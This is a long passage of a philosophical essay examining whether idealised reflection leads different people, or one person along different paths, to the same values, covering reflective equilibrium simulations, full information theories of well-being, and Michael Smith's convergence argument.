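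The simulations probably exaggerate how far people would diverge. Once an agent has accepted or rejected a case, it never reopens the verdict, so an early choice constrains everything that follows. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made verdicts permanent so that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but this may also prevent agents from reaching the same one. Real people change their minds about old cases. They also argue with each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who did so would agree much more often. Their main point still holds, because a single awkward case was enough to make Ruth and Colin diverge.

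### When repeated adjustment has one resting point

A simple mathematical model can illustrate what the one-answer claim requires of reflection. As a simplification, a number x stands for a person's moral outlook, and a rule turns x into a new number at each round of reflection.

Under the rule x → 0.5x + 5, someone who starts at 0 moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Someone who starts at 100 moves to 55, then 32.5, then 21.25. Both approach 10, which is a resting point: a number that the rule leaves unchanged. They began 100 apart, and after ten rounds they are about 0.1 apart.

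Under the rule x → 1.5x − 0.5x³, by contrast, someone who starts at 0.1 moves to about 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33, and eventually approaches 1. Someone who starts at −0.1 makes the same moves in the opposite direction and approaches −1. The gap between them grows from 0.2 towards 2, although both apply the same rule without error. Zero is also a resting point, but anyone who starts slightly to either side of it moves away.

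The rule x → 0.5x + 5 halves the distance between any two people each round. More generally, suppose a rule f shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor, so that d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ k × d(x, y) for some k below 1, where d(x, y) is the distance between x and y. Such a rule cannot have two resting points, because it would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer together. On the number line it always has exactly one, and every starting point leads there. The rule x → 1.5x − 0.5x³ fails the condition because it stretches small distances around zero by about half.

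Reflection is guaranteed to have a single resting point if it brings every pair of outlooks closer together, including pairs near a dividing line. A rule can also have a single resting point without meeting this condition. Ruth and Colin were near a dividing line when they applied Rule 1 to the suit. Their levels of confidence were similar, but making their views consistent led them to opposite conclusions.

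People may also keep giving weight to their starting views as they reflect. Suppose a person who begins at s follows the rule x → 0.5x + 4 + 0.1s. Each person's rule still halves the distance between any two positions, so each person has exactly one resting point, at 8 + 0.2s. But someone who begins at 0 ends at 8, while someone who begins at 100 ends at 28. Reflection removes four-fifths of their disagreement, and more reflection won't remove the rest.

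### What the formal model maximises

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, included this kind of loyalty in a formal model of the method. They represent a topic as a pool of sentences and their negations, together with arguments that fix which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. She looks for the combination of commitments and theory that maximises

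Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness.

Account measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a great deal. Faithfulness measures how many of her initial commitments she has kept, and adding new ones does not lower it. Each measure has a maximum of 1. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so giving more weight to one measure leaves less for the others.

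Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the model's weights, since a person who gives more weight to faithfulness will keep more of her starting commitments. The model does not determine what those weights should be.

The person first chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that she always stops. Every change raises Z, so she can never return to an earlier position, and there are only finitely many positions. But where she stops may depend on the commitments she started with.

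One of their examples shows how this can happen even to a single person. It has seven sentences: 1 and 2 are rival principles, and 3 to 7 can be read as verdicts on cases. Principle 1 implies verdicts 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Principle 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Someone starts by accepting all five verdicts, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. If she settles on principle 1, she gives up verdicts 6 and 7, and if she settles on principle 2, she gives up 3 and 4. Either way, account and systematicity reach 1, and she loses two initial commitments. Faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², where 2 is the number of lost commitments and 7 the number of sentences, so Z is about 0.992 in both cases. The model breaks ties at random, so she could end up with either principle.

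A small change in her starting commitments breaks the tie. If she initially rejects verdict 6, she settles on principle 1. The example is symmetrical, so someone who initially rejects verdict 4 instead settles on principle 2. These two people start out agreeing on verdicts 3, 5 and 7 and end up agreeing only on 5, even though each has improved her own position by the model's standard.

### Freivogel's simulations

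In 2023 Andreas Freivogel, a philosopher at the University of Bern, used the model to test whether reflective equilibrium brings different views together. He generated 13,000 sets of arguments about seven sentences and their negations, and gave each set two random collections of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. He weighted account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.1.

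Freivogel counted only runs that ended in what the model defines as a full equilibrium, where no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Otherwise, a defender of the method could have blamed disagreements on imperfect reflection. About half of the starting points, 13,621, led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these (77%) led to only one. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) they led to the same one.

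Two agents can move closer without reaching the same equilibrium, so Freivogel also checked whether their commitments were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both sets without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. This rise overstates how far the agents moved towards each other, because many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves and so were incompatible with every other set. An agent can remove her own contradictions without moving closer to anyone else. Freivogel's measure of similarity is more informative. It runs from 0, when two agents contradict each other on every sentence, to 1, when their commitments are identical. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

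He repeated the exercise with four other sets of weights. The table compares two of them with the original set, which is in the middle row. The starting similarities differ because only runs that reach a full equilibrium are counted, and the weights affect which runs do.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same equilibrium | Average similarity at the start | Average similarity at the end |
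|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 0.54 | 0.55 |

When systematicity had little weight and faithfulness had a lot, people's views hardly moved closer together. Freivogel thinks that systematicity explains most of the agreement, because few theories are both simple and far-reaching, so people who insist on one have fewer positions they can end up with. Rule 2 brought Ruth and Colin together in a similar way, by favouring a general claim over verdicts on cases. Someone who thinks that morality is untidy could fairly object that the agreement came from the preference for simple theories rather than from people's own values.

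In another set of simulations, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible starting point, 2,186 for each set. Typically, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different equilibria. So not everyone in the model could keep the views they started with. But in all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation belonged to another, so there was no question on which everyone was bound to agree. Freivogel concluded that reflective equilibrium can justify several rival views, but not just any view. Rawls had guessed that people might divide along a few main lines, but 22 equilibria is a large number for a topic with seven sentences.

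These figures are not estimates of how often people would agree, because the sentences had no content and the starting points were random. Real people share needs, emotions and much of their upbringing, which should help them agree. But a realistic moral question can involve more than a hundred sentences, which Freivogel expects to produce more ties and more possible end points. His agents, like Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, never learned that anyone disagreed with them. Even so, the simulations show that people can follow a precise version of the method to the best result it allows and still disagree.

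In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later compared the original model with three variants and concluded that the choice between them depends on the context. So even people who agree on reflective equilibrium have more than one candidate for the correct procedure. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?*, Freivogel (2024) used the model to examine the old complaint that the method stays too close to its starting point.

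Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, used the model to study when a more modest kind of agreement is possible or likely. In his later work, Rawls hoped that citizens with different moral outlooks could accept the same political conception of justice, each for reasons that held up in their own wide equilibrium. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian might both support freedom of religion without agreeing about what makes a life good. Citizens who agreed about justice in this way could still disagree about most of what to value.

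## Full information and one person's own desires, 1979–2013

Many theories of a person's own good idealise each person separately, since they don't need different people to end up valuing the same things. On what Sobel calls the full information account, a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew all about her options, including what it would be like to live with each. He traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's view that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being.

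Sobel also answers Enoch, who doubts that holders of the constitutive view have any reason to idealise. Someone carefully testing which ice cream a person likes best would have her clean her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. These steps make sure that she responds to the ice cream rather than to leftover toothpaste, without steering her towards a flavour that was the right answer all along. Information similarly lets a person's desires respond to what an option is really like, which seems a good reason to idealise. But the tester can undo the effect of one flavour before offering the next, whereas living one life may permanently change how a person responds to another.

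### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a person's desire rational if it would survive, or result from, *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, she repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Information is relevant if dwelling on it would change what she wants. Brandt included only information supported by the science of her day and publicly accessible evidence. He also ruled out praise, threats, moral language and the prestige of a therapist, so that any change in her desires would come from the information alone.

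The repetition matters because Brandt thought people acquire many desires by association, and that the associations weaken only with practice. Suppose Colin avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four. He knows most dogs are harmless, but he is still afraid. If he vividly reminds himself of this fact whenever he meets a dog, and nothing bad happens, the fear should fade. Brandt thought a craving for money that began in a poor childhood might fade in the same way.

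Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy gives a person more information and makes it vivid, and it removes only the desires that do not survive this. A desire formed so early that no fact weakens it counts as rational, however odd it is. Brandt accepted that people with different histories could end up with different desires. Agreement mattered more to his account of morality, on which an act is wrong if it would violate any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for their society. He knew that they might not all support the same code, because a selfish person could be just as selfish after the therapy.

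### Railton's adviser

A person's good can differ from what her fully informed self would want for itself. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times. Her fully informed self already knows the times, so it doesn't want to look them up.

Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of thought or of means–end reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, isn't thirsty himself but would want the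 thirsty Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Railton's procedure adds knowledge and competence to the motives a person already has, so people with different motives can get different advice. He regarded value as relational, like nourishment. Food is always nourishing for some creature or other, but people can still be wrong about what nourishes them, as Lonnie was about the milk. Railton's theory thus allows one correct procedure to give different people different answers, and an informed onlooker could agree that each answer is right for the person it concerns.

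If a person's good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it, as Loeb (1995) points out in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. Both points favour tying a person's good to her own motives. But the more closely her good depends on those motives, the less reason we have to expect it to match anyone else's.

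### Lewis and the word "we"

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted in 1999) defines a value as something of the right kind that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires his drug but hates that desire doesn't value the drug. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means imagining as completely as possible what it would be like for it to be realised. Lewis therefore required much less general knowledge than Railton did. To find out whether solitude is a value, Ruth has to imagine it thoroughly and notice whether she then wants to want it.

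On Lewis's theory, what is valuable depends partly on who "we" are. If "we" meant every human being, a few people with unusual dispositions could leave the world with no values at all. If it meant only the speaker, Ruth and Colin would be talking about different things whenever they discussed value. Lewis did not settle the size of the group in advance. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that it may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that in the limiting case someone who talks about what is valuable speaks only for himself. If all human beings would value the same things under ideal conditions, "we" can include all of them, and the relativity makes no practical difference. Lewis asserted neither that humans would agree nor that each person has private values, and his theory leaves that question to psychology.

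Values could also depend on dispositions that we might not have had. Suppose that everyone would in fact value kindness under ideal conditions, but that we might have evolved to value cruelty instead. Lewis denied that his theory implies cruelty would then have been a value, but admitted that it comes "too close for comfort". Agreement among all actual people would not remove the discomfort, since they might all have been disposed differently. He granted that, strictly speaking, there are no genuine values, because they would have to meet an impossible condition. Speaking loosely, he thought, we can call whatever comes close enough a value.

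Some later philosophers asked what happens when speakers wrongly assume that they share dispositions. In *Disagreeing in context*, Marques (2015) imagines two excellent cooks, one of whom calls cow's tongue disgusting and the other delicious. Dan López de Sa proposes that they seem to disagree because each speaks as if the other had the same standards. Marques thinks this can't be the full explanation. If two people dispute whether a lottery winner is rich, the disagreement disappears once they see that they have different standards of wealth, but the cooks still seem to disagree after spelling out their standards. Marques attributes the remaining disagreement to conflicting attitudes, which make it harder for people to coordinate. Similarly, on Lewis's theory, Ruth and Colin might both speak truly about what is valuable and still be unable to agree on how to bring up their children.

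### One set of facts, many ways to picture it

Brandt, Railton and Lewis all allow for differences between people, but each needs a procedure that yields a definite result for a single person. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman questioned whether Brandt's procedure does. Brandt wanted people to represent the facts as vividly as possible, as though each fact had one most vivid representation. But a person can represent the same fact in words, numbers or images, and from different points of view, and these representations may affect her desires differently.

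Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to become a surgeon. She can picture an operation, with the blood and the open abdomen, or the same patient walking home a week later. Both pictures are vivid and accurate, but she may want nothing to do with surgery after the first and want to start at once after the second.

Adding more facts will not settle how she should represent them. Using every accurate representation helps if she has overlooked one, but she can't hold them all in mind at once, so someone has to decide how long she spends on each and which she sees last. If we choose the mixture that gives her sensible desires, we have relied on our own view of what is sensible.

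### Lives that cannot all be tried

The difficulty grows when a person has to compare entire lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the full information approach unworkable. His premises are that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

If both claims are true, a written report won't be enough, and she has to live the lives herself. She might live them one after another and remember them all. But in one of Sobel's examples, an Amish person's experience of her life depends partly on her not knowing the alternatives. Someone who joins the community after many years as a stockbroker and a sailor can do the same work, but she doesn't find out what it is like to live there without those memories.

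The order in which someone experiences two lives can reverse their preference between them. Suppose Ruth is choosing between a quiet life on an island farm and a busy life in a city. On a scale from 0 to 10, she would give the farm 7 and the city 8 if she came to each fresh. Years on the farm would make her sensitive to noise and crowds and lower her rating of the city to 3, so she would prefer the farm. Years in the city would make her a little restless and lower her rating of the farm to 6, so she would prefer the city.

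| Order | Rating of the farm | Rating of the city | Ruth prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, then city | 7 | 3 | the farm |
| City, then farm | 6 | 8 | the city |

Ruth has experienced both lives in each case and has made no mistake about either, yet her preference depends on which came first. This is path dependence within one person. It doesn't affect every choice. Let g be the number of points by which she would prefer the city if she came fresh to both, a the amount by which the farm lowers her rating of the city, and b the amount by which the city lowers her rating of the farm. Each order leads her to prefer the life she tried first when

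−b < g < a.

Here g is 1, between −1 and 5. If she had initially rated the farm at 2, g would be 6, and she would prefer the city in either order. Order therefore matters when her initial ratings of the two lives are fairly close, or when one of the lives changes her a great deal.

We could try to remove the effect of order, as the ice-cream tester does, but two methods that both seem fair give opposite answers. One is to average her ratings over both orders, which gives the farm 6.5 and the city 5.5, so the farm ranks higher. The other is to erase her memory before each life, which restores the original ratings of 7 for the farm and 8 for the city, so the city ranks higher.

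### Amnesia and its problems

Sobel thought amnesia was the most plausible way to give someone all the experience she needs. She lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on. At the end she recovers all her memories and chooses. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out four of his objections to full information accounts, two of which concern the amnesia.

When Ruth's memories return, she will remember the farm as someone who also remembers the city. Remembering contentment is different from being content, and she may no longer be able to see what she saw in those mornings as a farmer. She could rely on the ratings she gave at the time, say 7 for the farm and 8 for the city. But if she gave high marks more sparingly as a farmer, that 7 may express as much satisfaction as a 9 would have in the city. Gibbard defends the view, which he attributes to Sidgwick among others, that comparing one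 person's satisfaction with another's is no harder in principle than comparing the satisfactions of a single person whose outlook changes (cited in Rosati 1995, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*).

The process might also drive her mad. We could require the adviser to stay sane, but perhaps nobody enough like Ruth to speak for her could stay sane through hundreds of lives.

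A person's outlook changes over time, so she has a series of informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Amnesia would not help with this "too many voices" objection. Choosing one self looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trade-offs. Asking her which self to trust doesn't help much either. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* raises a similar problem for preferences that change. If we use one of them to break a tie between lives, we still have to decide which one to use.

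Sobel's remaining objection is that the adviser might judge that Ruth's limited life is not worth living. People sometimes feel this way about living with severe brain damage, because they compare the damaged life with the one they have. The adviser might make the same comparison and overlook how good Ruth's life is for her. The objection casts doubt on the adviser's judgement but is less relevant to determinacy, because a biased adviser could still give a single answer.

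### Whether the adviser is still the same person

Rosati argued that even a clear judgement from the adviser might not count for Ruth. Her premise, as Norlin (1995) reports it in a review of her article, is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The adviser has lived many lives that Ruth hasn't, and those lives will have changed what the adviser cares about, so Ruth can reasonably ask why she should take its advice about her own life. Joe Carlsmith later developed a similar worry about idealised selves who have become alien to us.

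Rosati also doubted that anyone could appreciate every life at once. Some lives are rewarding only to the trusting and others only to the suspicious, and no one can be fully both. If the adviser keeps Ruth's temperament, she will misjudge the lives that suit other temperaments. If she takes on each temperament in turn, she has no standpoint of her own from which to compare them. Murphy (1999) quotes a related point from Sobel, that full information removes limitations that help shape our capacity to value things as we do.

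Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full information account against part of this criticism. Rosati had complained that the account identifies a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals, and so can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can be among her motives. This seems right for ideals she already has. If Ruth wants to become someone who doesn't need applause, her adviser can take that into account. But the reply doesn't cover ideals she would acquire only by living a certain way. The farmer may come to admire self-sufficiency and the city dweller ambition, but Ruth has neither ideal now.

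Loeb raised more practical objections. Learning everything relevant could take many lifetimes, and new information might reverse a judgement at any stage, so it is never safe to stop early. Brandt limited the information to the science of the person's own day, but Loeb thought this made her good depend implausibly on when she lived. He also doubted whether it makes sense to ask what a human being would want after absorbing more information than human psychology allows.

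One can reply that the question does make sense, because the laws of physics permit larger minds than ours. But they permit very many such minds. An engineer could enlarge Ruth's memory while keeping her boredom threshold the same, or raise both, and the two enlarged Ruths might want different things. So the reply shows that some mind could hold the facts, but not which of these minds would be Ruth's.

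### Settling for less, or holding a vote

A defender of full information could deny that Ruth has to live a life to judge it. She doesn't need ten years of toothache to know that she would prefer ten years without it. This is true of many comparisons, but mostly of those that path dependence never made difficult. The farm and the city are hard to compare because each would change her in a different way.

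A theory might also avoid Sobel's and Rosati's objections by requiring only a modest amount of information, because its adviser would not need to have lived every life. But there are many modest amounts of information, and Ruth might want the farm after one and the city after another.

Perhaps a theory of well-being shouldn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as "bald" is a useful word even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If some of Ruth's informed selves recommend the farm and others the city, we could say that neither life is better for her. I think this is the best defence of a theory of personal good, because the theory would still explain why both lives are better for her than prison. But we would have to give up on a single complete answer about what she should value.

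Muehlhauser and Williamson considered a practical use of these theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that an artificial intelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections would defeat the part of this proposal that deals with one person. Their answer takes up an idea of Nick Bostrom's. A computer simulates many versions of the person, which start at various times and develop along different paths. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another.

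The parliament's delegates need no amnesia, because none of them has to live every life, and they can reach a decision by voting. Muehlhauser and Williamson conclude that the model avoids three of Sobel's four objections. They accept that delegates might still look down on an ordinary life, and that no delegate would have the experience to compare her life with all the others. They also note that the choice of delegates matters, because if most of Ruth's possible lives would drive her mad, a random selection could fill the parliament with mad delegates.

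A parliament of the table's two informed Ruths splits one to one. If they can trade according to how much they care, and their points measure the same thing, the farm probably wins, because the Ruth who started there prefers it by 4 points and the other prefers the city by only 2. If we add two more Ruths who moved to the city first, at different ages, the city wins a simple vote by three to one. The result depends on the parliament's members and rules, which someone has to choose, so these are free parameters too.

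Muehlhauser and Williamson defend the model as a way to find out, fairly accurately, what is of value to a person, not as an account of what makes something valuable. An estimate can be useful without being perfect, and they say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliament had voted. I think this defence is fair on the tracking view, where there is already a truth to estimate. On the constitutive view, though, the vote would itself make the farm or the city better for Ruth, so each choice of delegates and rules would need a justification. The model improves the advice Ruth could get, but it doesn't restore determinacy to the theories Sobel was attacking.

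### When every path leads to the same place

If two exact copies of Ruth try the farm and the city in opposite orders and end up with opposite preferences, upbringing and temperament can't explain the difference, because the copies share both. Since even an exact copy of Ruth can disagree with her, nobody else can be sure of agreeing with her. The one-answer claim, understood as real agreement, therefore fails even before we compare Ruth with Colin.

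It fails only if the paths end in different places. Suppose again that a number stands for someone's outlook and each experience changes the number. If one experience adds 2 and another adds 3, the order makes no difference. But if one halves the number and the other adds 4, someone who starts at 10 finishes at 9 when the halving comes first and at 7 when it comes second.

Repeating the experiences may not help. Someone who keeps alternating between halving and adding 4 will settle into a cycle, close to 4 after each halving and close to 8 after each addition. Two people with very different starting attitudes will end up in the same cycle, but one may stop near 4 and the other near 8, depending on which experience came last.

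Mathematicians have shown that if a process always ends, and if further steps can bring the results back together whenever two different next steps are possible, then every path from the same starting point ends in the same place. For Ruth, this would require that further experience could lead her to the same outlook whether she tried the farm or the city first. Perhaps it could if her sensitivity to noise fades after a few more years in the city, but not if the farm has changed her for good.

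Some preferences may be the same on every path even if the whole outlook isn't. Ruth might prefer either life to prison whatever the order, the way of picturing the facts or the choice of delegates. If Colin did too, they would agree about prison however they were idealised, even though Ruth's own view of the farm could differ from one path to another.

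## Michael Smith's argument that rational desires converge, 1994–2024

Brandt, Railton and Lewis all allowed that idealisation might give different people different answers. Michael Smith thought reasons could not vary in this way. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that if fully rational people would want different things in the same circumstances, nobody would have a reason to do anything. He was fairly optimistic that fully rational people would want the same things.

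The book's title refers to a conflict between three claims, which Smith had set out in a 1989 symposium with Lewis. When Ruth judges that it is right to give to charity, she seems to express a belief. Anyone who judges this also seems bound to have some motivation to give, unless depression or some other failure of rationality prevents it. But motivation requires a desire, and Hume held that beliefs and desires are separate states, so no belief can guarantee a desire, whereas the first two claims together imply that a moral belief does.

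Smith's solution was to change what the belief is about. On his theory, when Ruth believes she has reason to give, she believes that she would want herself to give if she were fully rational. If she believes this but has no desire to give, her attitudes do not fit together. A rational person tries to make her attitudes fit, so Ruth's belief can lead her to acquire the desire.

### The argument step by step

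In outline, the argument of the book runs as follows:

1. If it is right for people to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, they have a reason to act that way in those circumstances.
2. A person has a reason to do something if she would want herself to do it, in her actual circumstances, if she were fully rational.
3. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires as coherent and unified as possible.
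4. Reasons are not relative to individuals. They exist only if all fully rational people would want themselves to do the same thing in the same circumstances.
5. Fully rational people would in fact come to want the same things.
6. So there are reasons, and some moral claims can be true.

"Reason" here means a normative reason, a consideration that justifies an action. Smith contrasts this with a motivating reason, the desire and belief that explain why someone acted. A man who mistakes petrol for gin has a motivating reason to drink it but no normative reason.

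The second premise resembles Railton's theory in treating the fully rational self as an adviser. The third premise adopts and extends Williams's account of deliberation. Smith thought Williams overemphasised imagination and neglected the search for a systematic justification of one's desires, which Smith modelled on reflective equilibrium. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) gives an example that fits Smith's account well. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire about strangers. When they try to unify their desires, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so they come to want everyone to flourish without having learned any new facts.

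The first four premises concern what we mean when we talk about reasons, and the fifth concerns whether anything in the world fits that meaning. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) describes these as two stages, in which he first spelled out the ordinary conception of morality and then tried to vindicate it. If the first stage succeeded and the second failed, every claim about reasons would be false, a view philosophers call an error theory. In *Is convergence in desires possible?*, Dalsotto (2018) notes that Smith kept an open mind about this outcome in the book, though he did not expect it.

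The fifth premise is a very strong version of the one-answer claim. It says that full rationality would give every possible rational being, not only every human, the same answer about what to value. Smith made it this strong because he thought objective morality could not depend on accidental agreement. Suppose everyone who actually exists wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. If morality rested on that agreement, the moral facts would have been different had they all wanted something else.

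### Whether relative reasons leave us anything to discuss

One of Smith's grounds for the fourth premise is that people can disagree about reasons. If Ruth says that one claim implies another and Colin denies it, at least one of them is mistaken, because "implies" means the same thing for both of them. Smith thought "reason" works the same way. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, compares the alternative to etiquette. If two groups have different codes of politeness, a member of one can call an action rude and a member of the other can deny it without contradiction. A person also has no particular reason to care that his behaviour is rude by another group's code, unless he wants to avoid giving offence.

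Sobel replies that relative reasons still give people a common subject matter. Suppose Ruth and Colin disagree about whether Ines has reason to learn the violin. If this depends on what Ines would want after deliberating properly, they are both talking about Ines, and they can't both be right. It may be hard to find out what she would want, but the evidence is the same for both of them, as it would be if they disagreed about how red wine affects her body.

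Sobel concedes that this does not cover every claim we might want to make. If reasons depend on each person's desires, there may be no reason against cruelty that applies to all rational agents as such. His reply therefore defends reasons in general, but not the kind of morality Smith argued for, which is supposed to apply to people whatever they want.

Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argues that moral disagreement, like aesthetic disagreement, can be genuine without convergence. Two people may disagree about whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock. Their disagreement is genuine even if no amount of reasoning would bring them to agree, and Smith himself did not expect convergence in aesthetic matters.

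Smith had worried about people who think it noble to collect scalps. He thought that if we grant that this belief gives them a reason to go scalp-hunting, we no longer disagree with them. Lenman answers with an example from arithmetic. The belief that 7 + 3 = 11 supports the belief that 7 + 3 is prime, and we can recognise this support while rejecting both beliefs. Similarly, we can recognise that the scalp-hunter has reasoned correctly from a starting point we find repellent and still oppose what he does.

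### Desires that a person merely happens to have

Smith's other argument for requiring convergence is that a person's actual desires are arbitrary. Ruth's upbringing gave her some desires, and a different upbringing would have given her others. If her reasons depended on these desires, they would depend on something that has no authority of its own. In 1989 Smith compared moral disapproval with a dislike of people who smile a lot. Someone with this dislike doesn't suppose that smilers are making a mistake, and she might be happy to lose the dislike. Smith thought that if our concern for justice had no better basis, we could not take our disapproval of unjust people seriously.

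Sobel distinguishes two readings of Smith's claim about arbitrary desires. Smith might be saying that people are psychologically unable to treat such desires as a source of reasons. But many philosophers sincerely believe that all their reasons come from arbitrary desires, and they still act on them. Or he could be saying that arbitrary desires do not provide reasons. Sobel replies that Smith cannot use this as a premise, because it is the point in dispute. Sobel sees nothing confused in thinking that a project he could rationally have lacked gives him reasons but gives other people none.

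Lenman similarly argues that no rule of reason requires Romeo to love Juliet, and that if we convinced Romeo of this, he would sensibly not care. Likewise, a man who likes beer has no reason for liking it, but liking it gives him a reason to buy it. It would be strange to argue that he has no reason to buy beer because he has no reason to like it.

Moral commitments seem different from a taste for beer, and Lenman explains the difference without appealing to reason. He wouldn't mind if a medicine took away his taste for Coca-Cola as a side effect. He would mind a great deal if it took away his aversion to betraying his friends, because he now thinks anyone without that aversion is contemptible. He can therefore condemn betrayal even in an imagined world where nobody objects to it. Smith pointed out that the people of that world could find Lenman's attitude just as peculiar, but Lenman expects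 any outlook to seem peculiar to people whose own outlook is different enough.

Lenman also thinks that people can justify their moral commitments by showing how other things they value support each one. This justification works only for an audience that shares some of those values. Smith wanted one that would work for any rational being, and Lenman doubts that one exists. They therefore disagree about a person who has no concern for justice. Smith's view implies that if this person is fully rational, it is false that they have a reason to be just. Lenman thinks we need not give up the claim that the person ought to be just, although nothing guarantees that it will persuade them.

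Requiring agreement for every reason also has the awkward consequence that someone could have no reasons at all. Sobel imagines a person who follows Smith's procedure perfectly and then discovers that other rational agents have ended up with different desires. On Smith's theory, she has no reason even to avoid pain. Smith could weaken the theory so that she loses only the reasons on which the others disagree. But suppose she likes chocolate ice cream and finds vanilla disgusting. If rational agents did not agree about this choice, Smith would have to say either that chocolate does her no more good than vanilla or that she has no reason to choose what does her good, and Sobel finds neither believable.

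### Beer, wine and personal ideals

Smith accommodates differences in taste by counting a person's preferences among her circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, the good wine at the local bar would give him a reason to go there. A wine drinker can likewise agree about good beer. Fully rational people could therefore differ in their tastes and still want the same thing for any given circumstances.

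Sobel thinks this is an achievement, because it lets Smith handle tastes as well as his Humean opponents do. But it works only for tastes. People who hold an ideal, in Gibbard's sense, want to live up to it even in situations where they would no longer care about it. In the following example, Ruth treats dressing fashionably as an ideal and Colin treats it as a taste.

| Question | Ruth's answer | Colin's answer |
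|---|---|---|
| What do I want to drink if I prefer beer? | Beer | Beer |
| What do I want to drink if I prefer wine? | Wine | Wine |
| How do I want to dress if I care about fashion? | Fashionably | Fashionably |
| How do I want to dress if I don't care about fashion? | Fashionably | However I like |

Adding preferences to the circumstances produces agreement in the first three rows but not in the last. Sobel sees two ways fully rational people could agree on every row of such a table.

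Fully rational people might treat all their preferences as tastes. Everyone would then want to satisfy whatever desires they had, so even a cruel person would have a reason to be cruel. A Humean could accept this kind of agreement, but Smith called his theory anti-Humean and meant it to exclude such results.

Alternatively, fully rational people might agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also hold the same ideals. This is the agreement Smith needs, and it would have to include personal ideals such as Ruth's. Gibbard calls these existential ideals because they concern what kind of person to be, and because the person who holds one does not think reason requires it.

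Sobel argues that existential ideals, which people regard as personal choices that reason leaves open, could not survive the convergence Smith describes. Suppose Ruth becomes fully rational and keeps her ideal of dressing fashionably. If other fully rational people lack this ideal, they have not converged. If reason leads them all to share it, Ruth would be wrong to regard it as a personal choice, and because a fully rational person has no false beliefs, she would have to stop doing so. Full convergence would therefore leave nobody with an ideal that was only their own, and Smith's account of deliberation does not explain why this would happen.

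Sobel suggests in a footnote that Smith could have admitted that people would not fully converge while remaining optimistic about right and wrong. Smith did not do this in the book, because its fourth premise applied to reasons of every kind.

### What past agreement can show

Smith's evidence for the fifth premise came from the history of moral argument. People who argue about morality tend to reach agreement, he claimed, and the best explanation is that they are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reasoning alone can reveal. He added that people already agree about a great deal, as their shared use of words such as "courage" and "brutality" shows, and that arguments have helped to end disagreements that once looked as entrenched as ours do now. Some disagreements remain, he argued, because people have not debated them freely and rationally.

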